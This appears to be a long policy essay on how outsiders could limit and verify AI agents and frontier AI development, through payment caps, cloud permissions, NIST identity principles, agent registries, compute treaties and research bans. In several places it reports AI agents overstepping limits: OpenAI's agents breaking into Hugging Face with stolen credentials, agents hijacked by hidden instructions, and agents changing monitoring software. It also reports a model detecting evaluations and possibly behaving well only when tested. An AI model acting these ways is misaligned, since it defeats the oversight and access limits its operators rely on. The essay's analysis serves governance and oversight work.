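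Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, noticed people oversharing credentials with their agents. NIST's first aims include finding ways to tell agents from people and to establish what a person has delegated. It can't compel banks to adopt the results, and Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in the same article, expects regulation will eventually be necessary. For now, she explains, credit card rules provide the legal protection against agents' fraudulent purchases. Those rules may fit poorly, because a bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent her card number had authorised what it bought.

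EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents. It may develop a marker to show banks when an agent is involved. This would make honest agents easy to recognise, but a payment without the marker could still involve an agent. Banks could encourage its use by giving marked payments better protection against errors.

If 20 agents share one corporate card, the bank sees one customer and can't tell which agent bought what, or whether a person did. Separate credentials for each agent, as in Mastercard's business scheme, would solve this for companies that use them. But an agent with a $500 approval limit could still buy $1,500 of software in three payments of $500, unless somebody added them up. Thoughtworks makes the broader point that ten purchases a company's rules allow individually might together leave the company dependent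 on one supplier, and no payment system checks for that.

### Payments without a bank

Some agents can pay without a card. In x402, an open standard for payments on the web, a website responds to a program's request with a price, and the program pays and repeats the request. The payment is often in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. When it goes directly from one digital wallet to another, there may be no bank to refuse it.

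Public blockchains, the shared ledgers that record most stablecoin transfers, would let anyone see the amount of a payment and the two wallets involved. It is harder to tell who made the payment, because a wallet's address doesn't reveal who owns it or whether a person or a program is using it. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze a wallet, but usually only after someone reports a problem, and by then the money may have moved.

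Users can still set a cap in the wallet's software, or put only $200 in the wallet. AP2's published samples include a mandate for an x402 payment, so the two systems can work together. According to Thoughtworks, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have joined the foundation that develops x402. Their membership may bring more of these payments through companies that regulators already supervise. An owner who wanted to avoid supervision could still have the agent use a wallet outside those companies.

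### The privacy cost of labelling agents

An ordinary card payment shows what a person bought. A mandate can also show what she would have accepted and the most she was willing to pay. An airline that knew about her $200 cap would have a reason to offer the $189 seat at $199.

AP2 therefore divides the information. The merchant sees the item but normally not the cap, while the credential provider sees the cap but not necessarily the item. The agent must also show each company only the limits that company needs to check. A matching code links the two mandates if there is a dispute. The division protects the buyer only if the companies are separate. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, so a large shop with its own wallet and payment processor could see both the item and the cap.

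If an agent used the same key for every purchase, a bank could spot one that kept trying to exceed its limits, but companies could also link a person's spending on medicines, travel and donations. A new key for each mandate would make such tracking harder but would also hide repeated misbehaviour. Regulators probably don't need identities for most purposes. Banks could report the number and size of agent payments and how many a person had approved, and hand over individual records only in an investigation.

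### Actions that cost nothing

A spending cap can limit more than shopping. An agent that wanted to run copies of itself on rented chips would have to pay for them. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $200 buys 100 hours. At 40% of peak speed, this gives

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about one 70,000th of the European training threshold, so even a modest cap would prevent the agent from renting enough chips with that money for a large training run.

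A spending cap wouldn't restrict an agent inside an AI company, because the agent already runs on the company's chips without paying for them. It also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database, emailing a confidential file or changing the code that trains the next model. Even a spending limit of zero wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems, because they got in with stolen login credentials.

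## Limits on what agents can reach: identity and cloud permissions

A computer system usually decides whether to allow a request by checking the credentials that come with it, regardless of who or what sent them, which is why stolen login credentials work. An agent can open a file or delete a database only if a system accepts its credentials and confirms that it has the right permission. A company can therefore limit its agents' delegated authority quite tightly by giving each one its own identity and a short list of permissions, without having to predict what the model will try to do.

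The large cloud companies now sell tools for this. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, is generally available.

### One agent, from its identity to its log

Suppose a furniture company wants an agent to answer its sales staff's questions about prices. The prices are in three files in one folder of the company's Microsoft cloud account. The agent also checks the files for mistakes every night, with nobody signed in.

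The company issues the agent's identity itself, using Microsoft's directory. An administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for one or more agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, the blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to obtain access for every agent identity created from it. The agent identity has no password or key of its own. The request that creates the blueprint includes a field for sponsors, the people responsible for the blueprint.

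The administrator then assigns the agent a cloud role, a named set of permissions that applies to a particular part of the account. This role lets the agent read files only in the price folder. To work with the sales staff, the agent also needs delegated permissions, which let it use some of a signed-in person's access. That person or an administrator must consent to these permissions.

When Maria in sales asks the agent for the price of a desk, the blueprint exchanges proof of her sign-in for an access token. The token is a short signed message that the agent sends with each request. Microsoft documents what the token contains when the agent acts for a person and when it acts alone.

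| Question | Token for answering Maria | Token for the nightly check |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf? | Maria's ID | The agent's own ID |
| Who is acting? | The agent's ID, with a marker for agent identities | The agent's ID, with the same marker |
| For what? | Delegated permissions at one service | The agent's own permissions at one service |
| Until when? | An expiry time | An expiry time |
| Which model? | No field for this | No field for this |

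The storage service checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it is meant for that service. It then checks the permissions, and refuses the request if any check fails. Traditional tokens contain only broad permissions, such as reading files, so the limit to one folder may appear only in the role assignment, which the cloud company stores separately. An auditor would need both records to know that the agent could read only three files.

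Microsoft's sign-in log records that the agent obtained a token, and includes the blueprint's ID if there is one. The storage service can also log each file the agent opens, although the company may have to switch this on. Neither log contains Maria's question or the agent's reason for opening a file. Those are in the agent's transcript, which may be on another company's servers.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar system. AWS signs a token that contains both the agent's identity and the user's, so other services can consider both before granting access.

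### Two agents on the same model

The furniture company has a second agent that administers its whole cloud account. It runs on the same model as the price agent but has the Owner role in Microsoft's cloud. Suppose the account contains 40,000 files and the customer database.

| | Price agent | Account agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same | The same |
| Files it may read | 3 | 40,000 |
| What it may change | Nothing | Any file, machine or permission |
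| Worst likely result if a hidden instruction hijacks it | A competitor gets three price lists | The database disappears, and new agents with equal rights appear |

A regulator who knew only the model's name could not tell these agents apart, and a rule based on training compute or public release would treat them identically. The price agent would still have permission to read only three files if it ran on the most capable model on the market. The account agent could still delete the database, perhaps by mistake, if it ran on a much weaker one.

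The permission list mostly, but not completely, determines what an agent can do. One of the price files might contain a forgotten password to the customer database. The price agent might also be able to send requests to the account agent and so use its permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that even a strictly limited agent may extend its access by exploiting software flaws or finding stray credentials. The choice of model does matter here, because a model that is better at hacking is more likely to find a way around the list, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

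An attacker who steals the key that signs the tokens can get past every check. In one attack cited by NIST, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). A forged token can carry the ID of a real user or agent, so investigators who rely on the log may blame the wrong one.

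### Who can see the list and the log

The furniture company can see its own permission list and logs. AWS describes its directory as the single source of truth for all agent identities within the customer's organisation. Outsiders normally have no access to the directory.

The cloud provider stores much of the same information, so it could in principle count the agents with Owner roles across all its customers. It may not know what those agents are for, and contracts and privacy law limit what its staff may look at. It also has no record of what an agent does on another company's website. Under the final NIST guidance on tokens, providers protect the signing keys and issue the tokens, while customers set the access rules and review permissions. The two have to cooperate to revoke access or investigate an incident.

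No agency routinely receives the list or the log from ordinary companies. Regulators can subpoena them after something goes wrong, and bank examiners may review a bank's access controls.

A developer that runs agents on its own servers issues the identities, sets the permissions and stores the logs itself, with no outside provider involved. Its administrators may be able to alter all three. An AI company's agents may have permission to start training runs or change monitoring software, which matters far more to a regulator than access to a company's price lists. Embedded evaluators could read those permissions, but only if the company allowed it.

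### What the AI Agent Index found

The most systematic evidence about how much outsiders know comes from a survey of public products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, act on a computer and handle a range of tasks. It also needed substantial public interest or a developer that was large or prominent in AI. The survey excluded agents that companies use only internally.

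The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites and other public sources, and where possible created accounts to look at the products. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 agents' developers replied with substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For safety, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, though they may have run tests that they never described publicly.

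The results on identity matter more here:

- 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- Seven published stable technical labels and internet addresses by which a website could recognise them.
- Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that a website could check where they came from.

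Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Four agents had no documented stop option, and some business platforms let customers stop all agents at once but not individual ones.

The index describes what products allow, not the authority customers give them. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, asks for approval of an agent's actions by default, but the customer can change this. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Even a perfect index of products would therefore not show that the furniture company had made one of its agents an Owner. The index's cut-off was the end of 2025, so some developers may have improved since.

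### NIST's work on standards

At the start of 2026, NIST asked the public about the security of AI agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It called for systems that distinguish agents from people, record what a user has delegated, and log each agent's actions under its own identity. The proposal dealt mainly with agents inside companies and left out untrusted agents from outside, which are the hardest to identify.

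More than 600 responses followed. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles, which now also cover consumer agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. A tamper-evident log that the agent can't change would record its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide with worked examples.

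Those principles are advisory. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST and two US security agencies also issued ten advisory practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, one of which is to notify the government. The security writer Parnes (2026) complains that these practices leave victims exposed, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

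### Identifiers, monitoring and registries

In 2024, Chan and his co-authors set out three ways to make agents more visible. An agent identifier shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring could catch a forbidden action as it happens, and activity logs let someone reconstruct it later. For each, they describe versions that collect more or less data, because more informative versions are more intrusive.

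ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes to be confident that a request came from that product. The signature doesn't show what else the agent can reach. As with EMVCo's possible marker for card payments, a missing signature doesn't prove that the visitor is human.

Lawmakers in at least two countries proposed registers of AI agents in 2026. Estonia's draft would let a person register an "agent code", separate from their own identity, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. Officials first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but later limited the scheme to individuals, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The scheme would not cover the furniture company's agents.

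Cybernetica, a company that helped to build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the country's bill on registering AI agents. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration is not enough and that agents need a way to prove their identity and sign documents that is as strong as a national ID card. He is right that a code anyone can copy would not identify an agent. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved the bill but no ministry had, and the government planned to send it to parliament in early November, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*.

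In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June that would create a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes these agents as operating like fiduciaries, who must put the user's interests first. The user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. This is closer to a permission list than Estonia's code is. But the draft concerns agents that act for consumers on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so an agent that administers a company's servers or works inside an AI laboratory would not have to register. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls the draft a consumer-protection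 measure and thinks several things it depends on, such as agents whose behaviour consumers can understand, don't exist yet.

### Privacy, secrecy and shared passwords

Maria's employer could learn a lot about her from a complete log of what the agent did for her, and a government that collected such logs could learn a lot about everybody. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) mentions the option of deleting logs after a fixed period, which would reduce this danger but leave investigators with less evidence. In the case of Australia's Medicare portal, a warning arrived 83 days after the breach. A company that kept logs for only 30 days would by then have deleted its records of the breach.

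The permission list contains far less personal information than the record of who opened which file. A company could delete that record after a month and still keep every change to the agents' permissions for years. A regulator could learn how much authority the company had delegated to its agents without reading anybody's work.

Companies would object that even a permission list reveals which systems they run and which agents an attacker should target. As with reports on internal use, a regulator could collect only totals, such as the number of agents with administrator roles, and read the full list at the company.

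Permission lists are easier to monitor than logs because they are much shorter. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each logs one action every ten seconds, they produce 8.64 million entries a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one entry in 10,000 would raise 864 false alarms daily. If each agent had 20 permissions, the full list would be 20,000 lines, and a simple program could compare it with the previous day's and show the few changes.

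Shared credentials are harder to deal with. If Maria gave the agent her own password, the log would show only Maria, and the agent could do whatever she could. NIST warns that companies struggle to keep a central list of agents that run on employees' own computers and accounts. A company might notice an account that makes 20 requests a second or works all night, but a slower agent's activity would look like an employee's.

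Human approval doesn't solve this either if the agent asks too often. If Maria got 200 requests a day and spent 30 seconds on each, she would spend 100 minutes approving them, and would probably start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue. Approval is better saved for rare and irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

### Revoking access and checking permissions afterwards

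The furniture company can stop an agent quickly if the agent has its own identity. If an administrator removes the agent's cloud role, the storage service should refuse its requests within minutes, because the service looks up the role separately from the token. If the company disables the blueprint, none of the agents created from it should be able to get new tokens.

Tokens that an agent already has may keep working after the company disables the agent. Microsoft's sample token is valid for 29,100 seconds, or just over eight hours. Suppose a thief copies such a token an hour after its issue, and the company disables the agent at once. Unless the service also checks for revoked tokens, the thief can make 25,500 requests, at one a second, before the token expires. A ten-minute token would allow at most 600 at that rate. The company can also tie a token to a key that the thief doesn't have,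 as NIST recommends. None of these measures recovers data that the thief has already copied.

Auditors can also examine permissions after an incident. If the account agent deleted the customer database, they could look up who made it an Owner and when, and check whether its job required that role. They would need a record of past changes, because an administrator might remove the role before they look.

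Regulators could enforce limits on agents' permissions without watching every agent. A law could require a named person to approve every agent with an administrator role, and require companies to keep the approval records for several years. After a serious incident, the regulator could ask both the company and its cloud provider for a list of these agents. If the company declared nine and the provider's records showed twelve, the regulator would have evidence of a breach that did not depend on the company's word. However, neither list would include an agent running under an employee's account.

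If a developer runs everything on its own servers, there is no second list to compare. Other organisations can still protect their own systems by refusing the agent's requests and cancelling any credentials it has obtained. They can't remove the agent's permission to start a training run or switch off a monitor inside the laboratory. A regulator that ordered the developer to remove those permissions would need someone inside to confirm that it had.

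## Whether to limit what is visible or open up what is hidden

Legislators who can't see inside an AI laboratory can either set only limits that outsiders can check, such as a cap on training, or get access to the hidden activity first and decide on limits later. Researchers and commentators proposed both approaches in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but whether anyone could enforce their proposals is a separate, narrower question.

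### Capping training through control of chips

The most ambitious plan for a visible limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings that inspectors can visit.

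The number is clear, and inspectors at a declared site could stop a run by refusing approval. Undeclared sites are the weak point. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would need proportionally less time:

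| Size of hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP, the limit for a new model | Time to 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Just over a day |

The last column is more worrying. Many existing models have open weights, so the draft doesn't try to stop people using them and limits only how much further training anyone may give them. But it also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. Someone could use those chips to break the limit on further training in ten weeks, with no inspector watching. Inference-only chips, as in the "hardwired pause", wouldn't solve this either while ordinary chips remain in circulation.

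Scher and colleagues also accept that a cap wouldn't be enough by itself. They assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which is close to the halving every eight months that Ho and colleagues found. At that rate, after three years governments would have to lower the maximum size of an undeclared cluster from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one (16 ÷ 3³) to keep the same protection.

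Finke (2026) also argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a great power would lose little materially by breaking the agreement unless the signatories could switch off one another's chips. Without that ability, it would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and then for unspecified action to disrupt the offender's work, but that threat would be hard to carry out against a country with nuclear weapons.

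### Checking models before release

An October 2026 article in Observer, an American news site, proposes slowing only the release of new models while companies keep investing in chips and research. It compares AI with medicine, where laboratories may create dangerous compounds but a drug has to pass safety tests before pharmacies can sell it. Government regulators or independent evaluators could do the equivalent tests for AI.

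A regulator could enforce this more easily than any of the other proposals, at least for hosted models. Everyone can see an unapproved release, and the suspension of Fable 5 took one evening. The check on open weights would have to come before publication, since nobody can recall them afterward.

Defining what counts as a pass is harder. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes outside tests of OpenAI's Astra model in which the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether it was safe. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a regulator can enforce the rule perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

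Rodriguez also objects that such checks come after the model exists, when someone could steal it or it might escape. The attack on Hugging Face supports her objection, because one of the models involved was never meant for sale. The medical comparison does too, because drug regulators oversee development by requiring trial plans in advance.

### Transparency first, limits later

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would first open up what is hidden. They work mainly at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They therefore favour measures that have few downsides even if the danger never appears, such as better public information and research on verification. If slowing down became necessary, they would have the government set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely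 to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models.

This plan is easy to start because it sets no limit at first, but it is harder to decide when a company has crossed the threshold that triggers one. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish their progress in automating research, but recommend against a law that forces them to. They would reserve compulsory public disclosure for matters such as risk management and incidents. The government might therefore depend on voluntary reports to learn that a company has crossed the threshold.

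Two federal bills would help with this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, much as California does. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. This trigger is closer to the threshold Fist and colleagues have in mind, but companies would still be the first to judge whether a model had met it. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed this kind of threshold.

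Officials would also struggle to check that a company had moved resources to safety. Suppose it had to shift a fifth of its research computing. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and easier to sell, so the company could comply by relabelling work it had planned anyway.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would add a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover.

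That omission matters because an enforcer needs the definition before anything else. The draft treaty permits work on medical diagnosis, for example, but a more efficient way to train a tumour-detection model might also work for a chatbot. Scher proposes requiring high-risk organisations to register their research plans in advance. An inspector would then need to show only that an experiment was missing from the register, which is easier than arguing about its purpose.

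Detection is much harder. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the hardware their original experiments used, based on the papers that introduced them. By these estimates, a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

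The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is on the list. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had about a twelfth of the computing speed of one H100. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of the same size today would let a developer use a legal run of 10^24 FLOP to match the performance that previously took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

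Eight H100s fit in a single server, which is far too small to find with satellites or electricity records. The draft treaty wouldn't require their owner to declare them. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". He and Barnett work at MIRI, which wants a halt to be enforceable, so they had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, and he did not study closed models or reinforcement learning. The hardware used to develop innovations also grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and if that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 1,000 H100s. A cluster that large would be easier to see than one server, but it is still about the size at which satellite searches fail.

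Scher has a better reason for hope, which is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team would therefore eventually need a large cluster to test its discovery or profit from it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run on declared chips, they could look for unregistered methods and catch them when somebody tried to use them, though they would miss the earlier research.

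To find the team earlier, governments would depend on people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can push the field forward, and he rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. The size of the project makes a large difference. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. For teams of 100 and of five, the chance that at least one person does so is

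1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison holds for any small number. Five people directing AI agents might soon do the work of 100, and the agents can't be relied on to report anyone. A ban on research would therefore become harder to enforce just as automated research became more worrying.

Many of Scher's 28 mechanisms would also be intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that governments could misuse them for political repression. Counting chips has much smaller drawbacks.

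### Whether limits push activity out of sight

Limiting a visible activity may push it somewhere harder to see. This argument is common in debates about AI, but the evidence for it varies widely.

| Limit | Where the activity might go | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on selling chips to China | Smuggling, and rented chips in third countries | Documented |
| The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground | Underground tests | Documented |
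| Rules that delay a model's release | Longer internal use | Companies do use models internally for weeks before release, but no law caused the known delays |
| The order against Fable 5 | More use by Anthropic's American staff | Conjecture |
| Training-compute thresholds | Distilled models, or more computation at inference | Developers do both, apparently for commercial reasons |

Chip controls are the clearest case in AI. The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and four years later it was still closing routes around the controls. A November 2026 rule on overseas data centres requires licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Some Chinese companies might have rented chips abroad anyway, but the controls gave them a much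 stronger reason to do so. Smuggled chips are a better example of activity going out of sight, because officials learned enough about the rented ones to write a rule.

The claim about release is weaker. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, which shows that internal use can continue without release, but not that a ban on release would increase internal use. A ban might free up chips that would have served customers, but it would also cost the company the revenue that pays for research. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the ban lasts. A company could use a few weeks of spare capacity for experiments, but a year without sales would hurt it badly.

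A limit on visible uses of AI can help even if it is certain to shift activity to hidden ones. If a government blocks the release of a model that helps criminals write malware, the criminals can't use it, even if the developer's engineers still do. The limit fails only if the danger comes from the engineers' use.

### The 1963 test ban

Cold War negotiators faced the same choice. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where they could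 detect violations without inspections, but not underground.

The treaty worked as a public-health measure. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the open air, and radioactive fallout declined, although France and China didn't join and went on testing above ground for years. But the treaty did very little to limit weapons. The two superpowers carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. In 1974 they agreed to cap each test at 150 kilotons, but the cap didn't enter into force until 1990, after they had settled on better verification. A ban on all tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force.

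Whether that was a success or an evasion depends on what people wanted from it. The precedent is useful to people who want to regulate release, because the harm they worry about comes from the public's access to a model, much as fallout came from open-air tests. It offers little to those worried about AI systems that design their successors, since developers could continue that work in private, and the public might lose interest once the visible part of the problem had gone.

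Limits on the internal use of AI are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. A large underground explosion shakes instruments in other countries, which eventually made the 1974 cap verifiable. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect a company's internal use of a model unless inspectors can read its logs.

### Assurance and secrecy between states

Reading those logs creates a new problem when the inspectors work for a rival state. The War on the Rocks article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Missile silos are fairly easy to count from space. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector who checks it may see a company's secrets. AI data centres fall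 in between, because they are large and easy to find, but one cluster may do commercial, scientific and military work.

If Chinese inspectors received the daily chip-hours of an American laboratory's largest cluster, they could tell from jumps and drops when a big training run started and ended, and guess the date of the next model. Quarterly totals would hide those dates, but 10,000 H100s can reach the European threshold in about 29 days, so the inspectors might not learn of a forbidden run until two months after it finished. Better analysis software wouldn't remove this conflict, because software that spots forbidden runs in the data can also extract more secrets from it, including from records stored years earlier.

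As a remedy, the article proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had kept. Recomputation on a sealed machine is meant to do this, but nobody has yet shown that it would work against a determined state.

The two governments were far from this stage in late 2026. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, with no means of verification or enforcement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely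 for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

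This limit on delegated authority applies inside the most secret organisations either country has. An inspector would need to know whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply clicked "approve", and neither army is likely to show a rival that, so neither side can catch the other breaking the promise. The negotiators of 1963 left out the limits they couldn't verify, but Trump and Xi seem to have started with one. The promise may still help if it influences how each army designs its systems.

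Distrust also affects proposals to slow down. China has voiced concern that American executives' calls for slower development are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up, according to Observer, and Trump has said he opposes guardrails. A leader who expects a small advantage in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept inspections.

### Evidence that would change minds

A trial could settle part of the argument over chip controls. One government team would hide working clusters of different sizes, and another would search for them with the powers a treaty would give it. If 30 of the clusters had 1,000 H100s each and the searchers found them all, the true miss rate could still be up to about 10% (3 ÷ 30, by the rule of three for rare events). That would still be far better evidence than the existing classifier test, which used only four small sites. If the searchers missed half,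 a ban at 10^24 FLOP would look unenforceable.

To judge whether governments could enforce research limits, someone would need to repeat Barnett's analysis with the leading companies' internal records, including those on failed experiments and reinforcement learning. If most recent advances needed thousands of chips, governments could enforce much of a research ban through the same inspections as the training cap. If eight chips were still enough, they would have to rely on informants and surveillance.

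The case for regulating only release would be weaker if a large share of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified had dealt with agents running on unreleased models, because that would show that development harms outsiders before any product exists. If officials took months to learn that a company had automated most of its research, the second stage of the transparency-first plan would start too late.

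The displacement argument could be tested with existing data. Anthropic's access logs for 12 to 30 June 2026 should show whether its American staff used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more, less or not at all while the order was in force. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could ask to see the logs.
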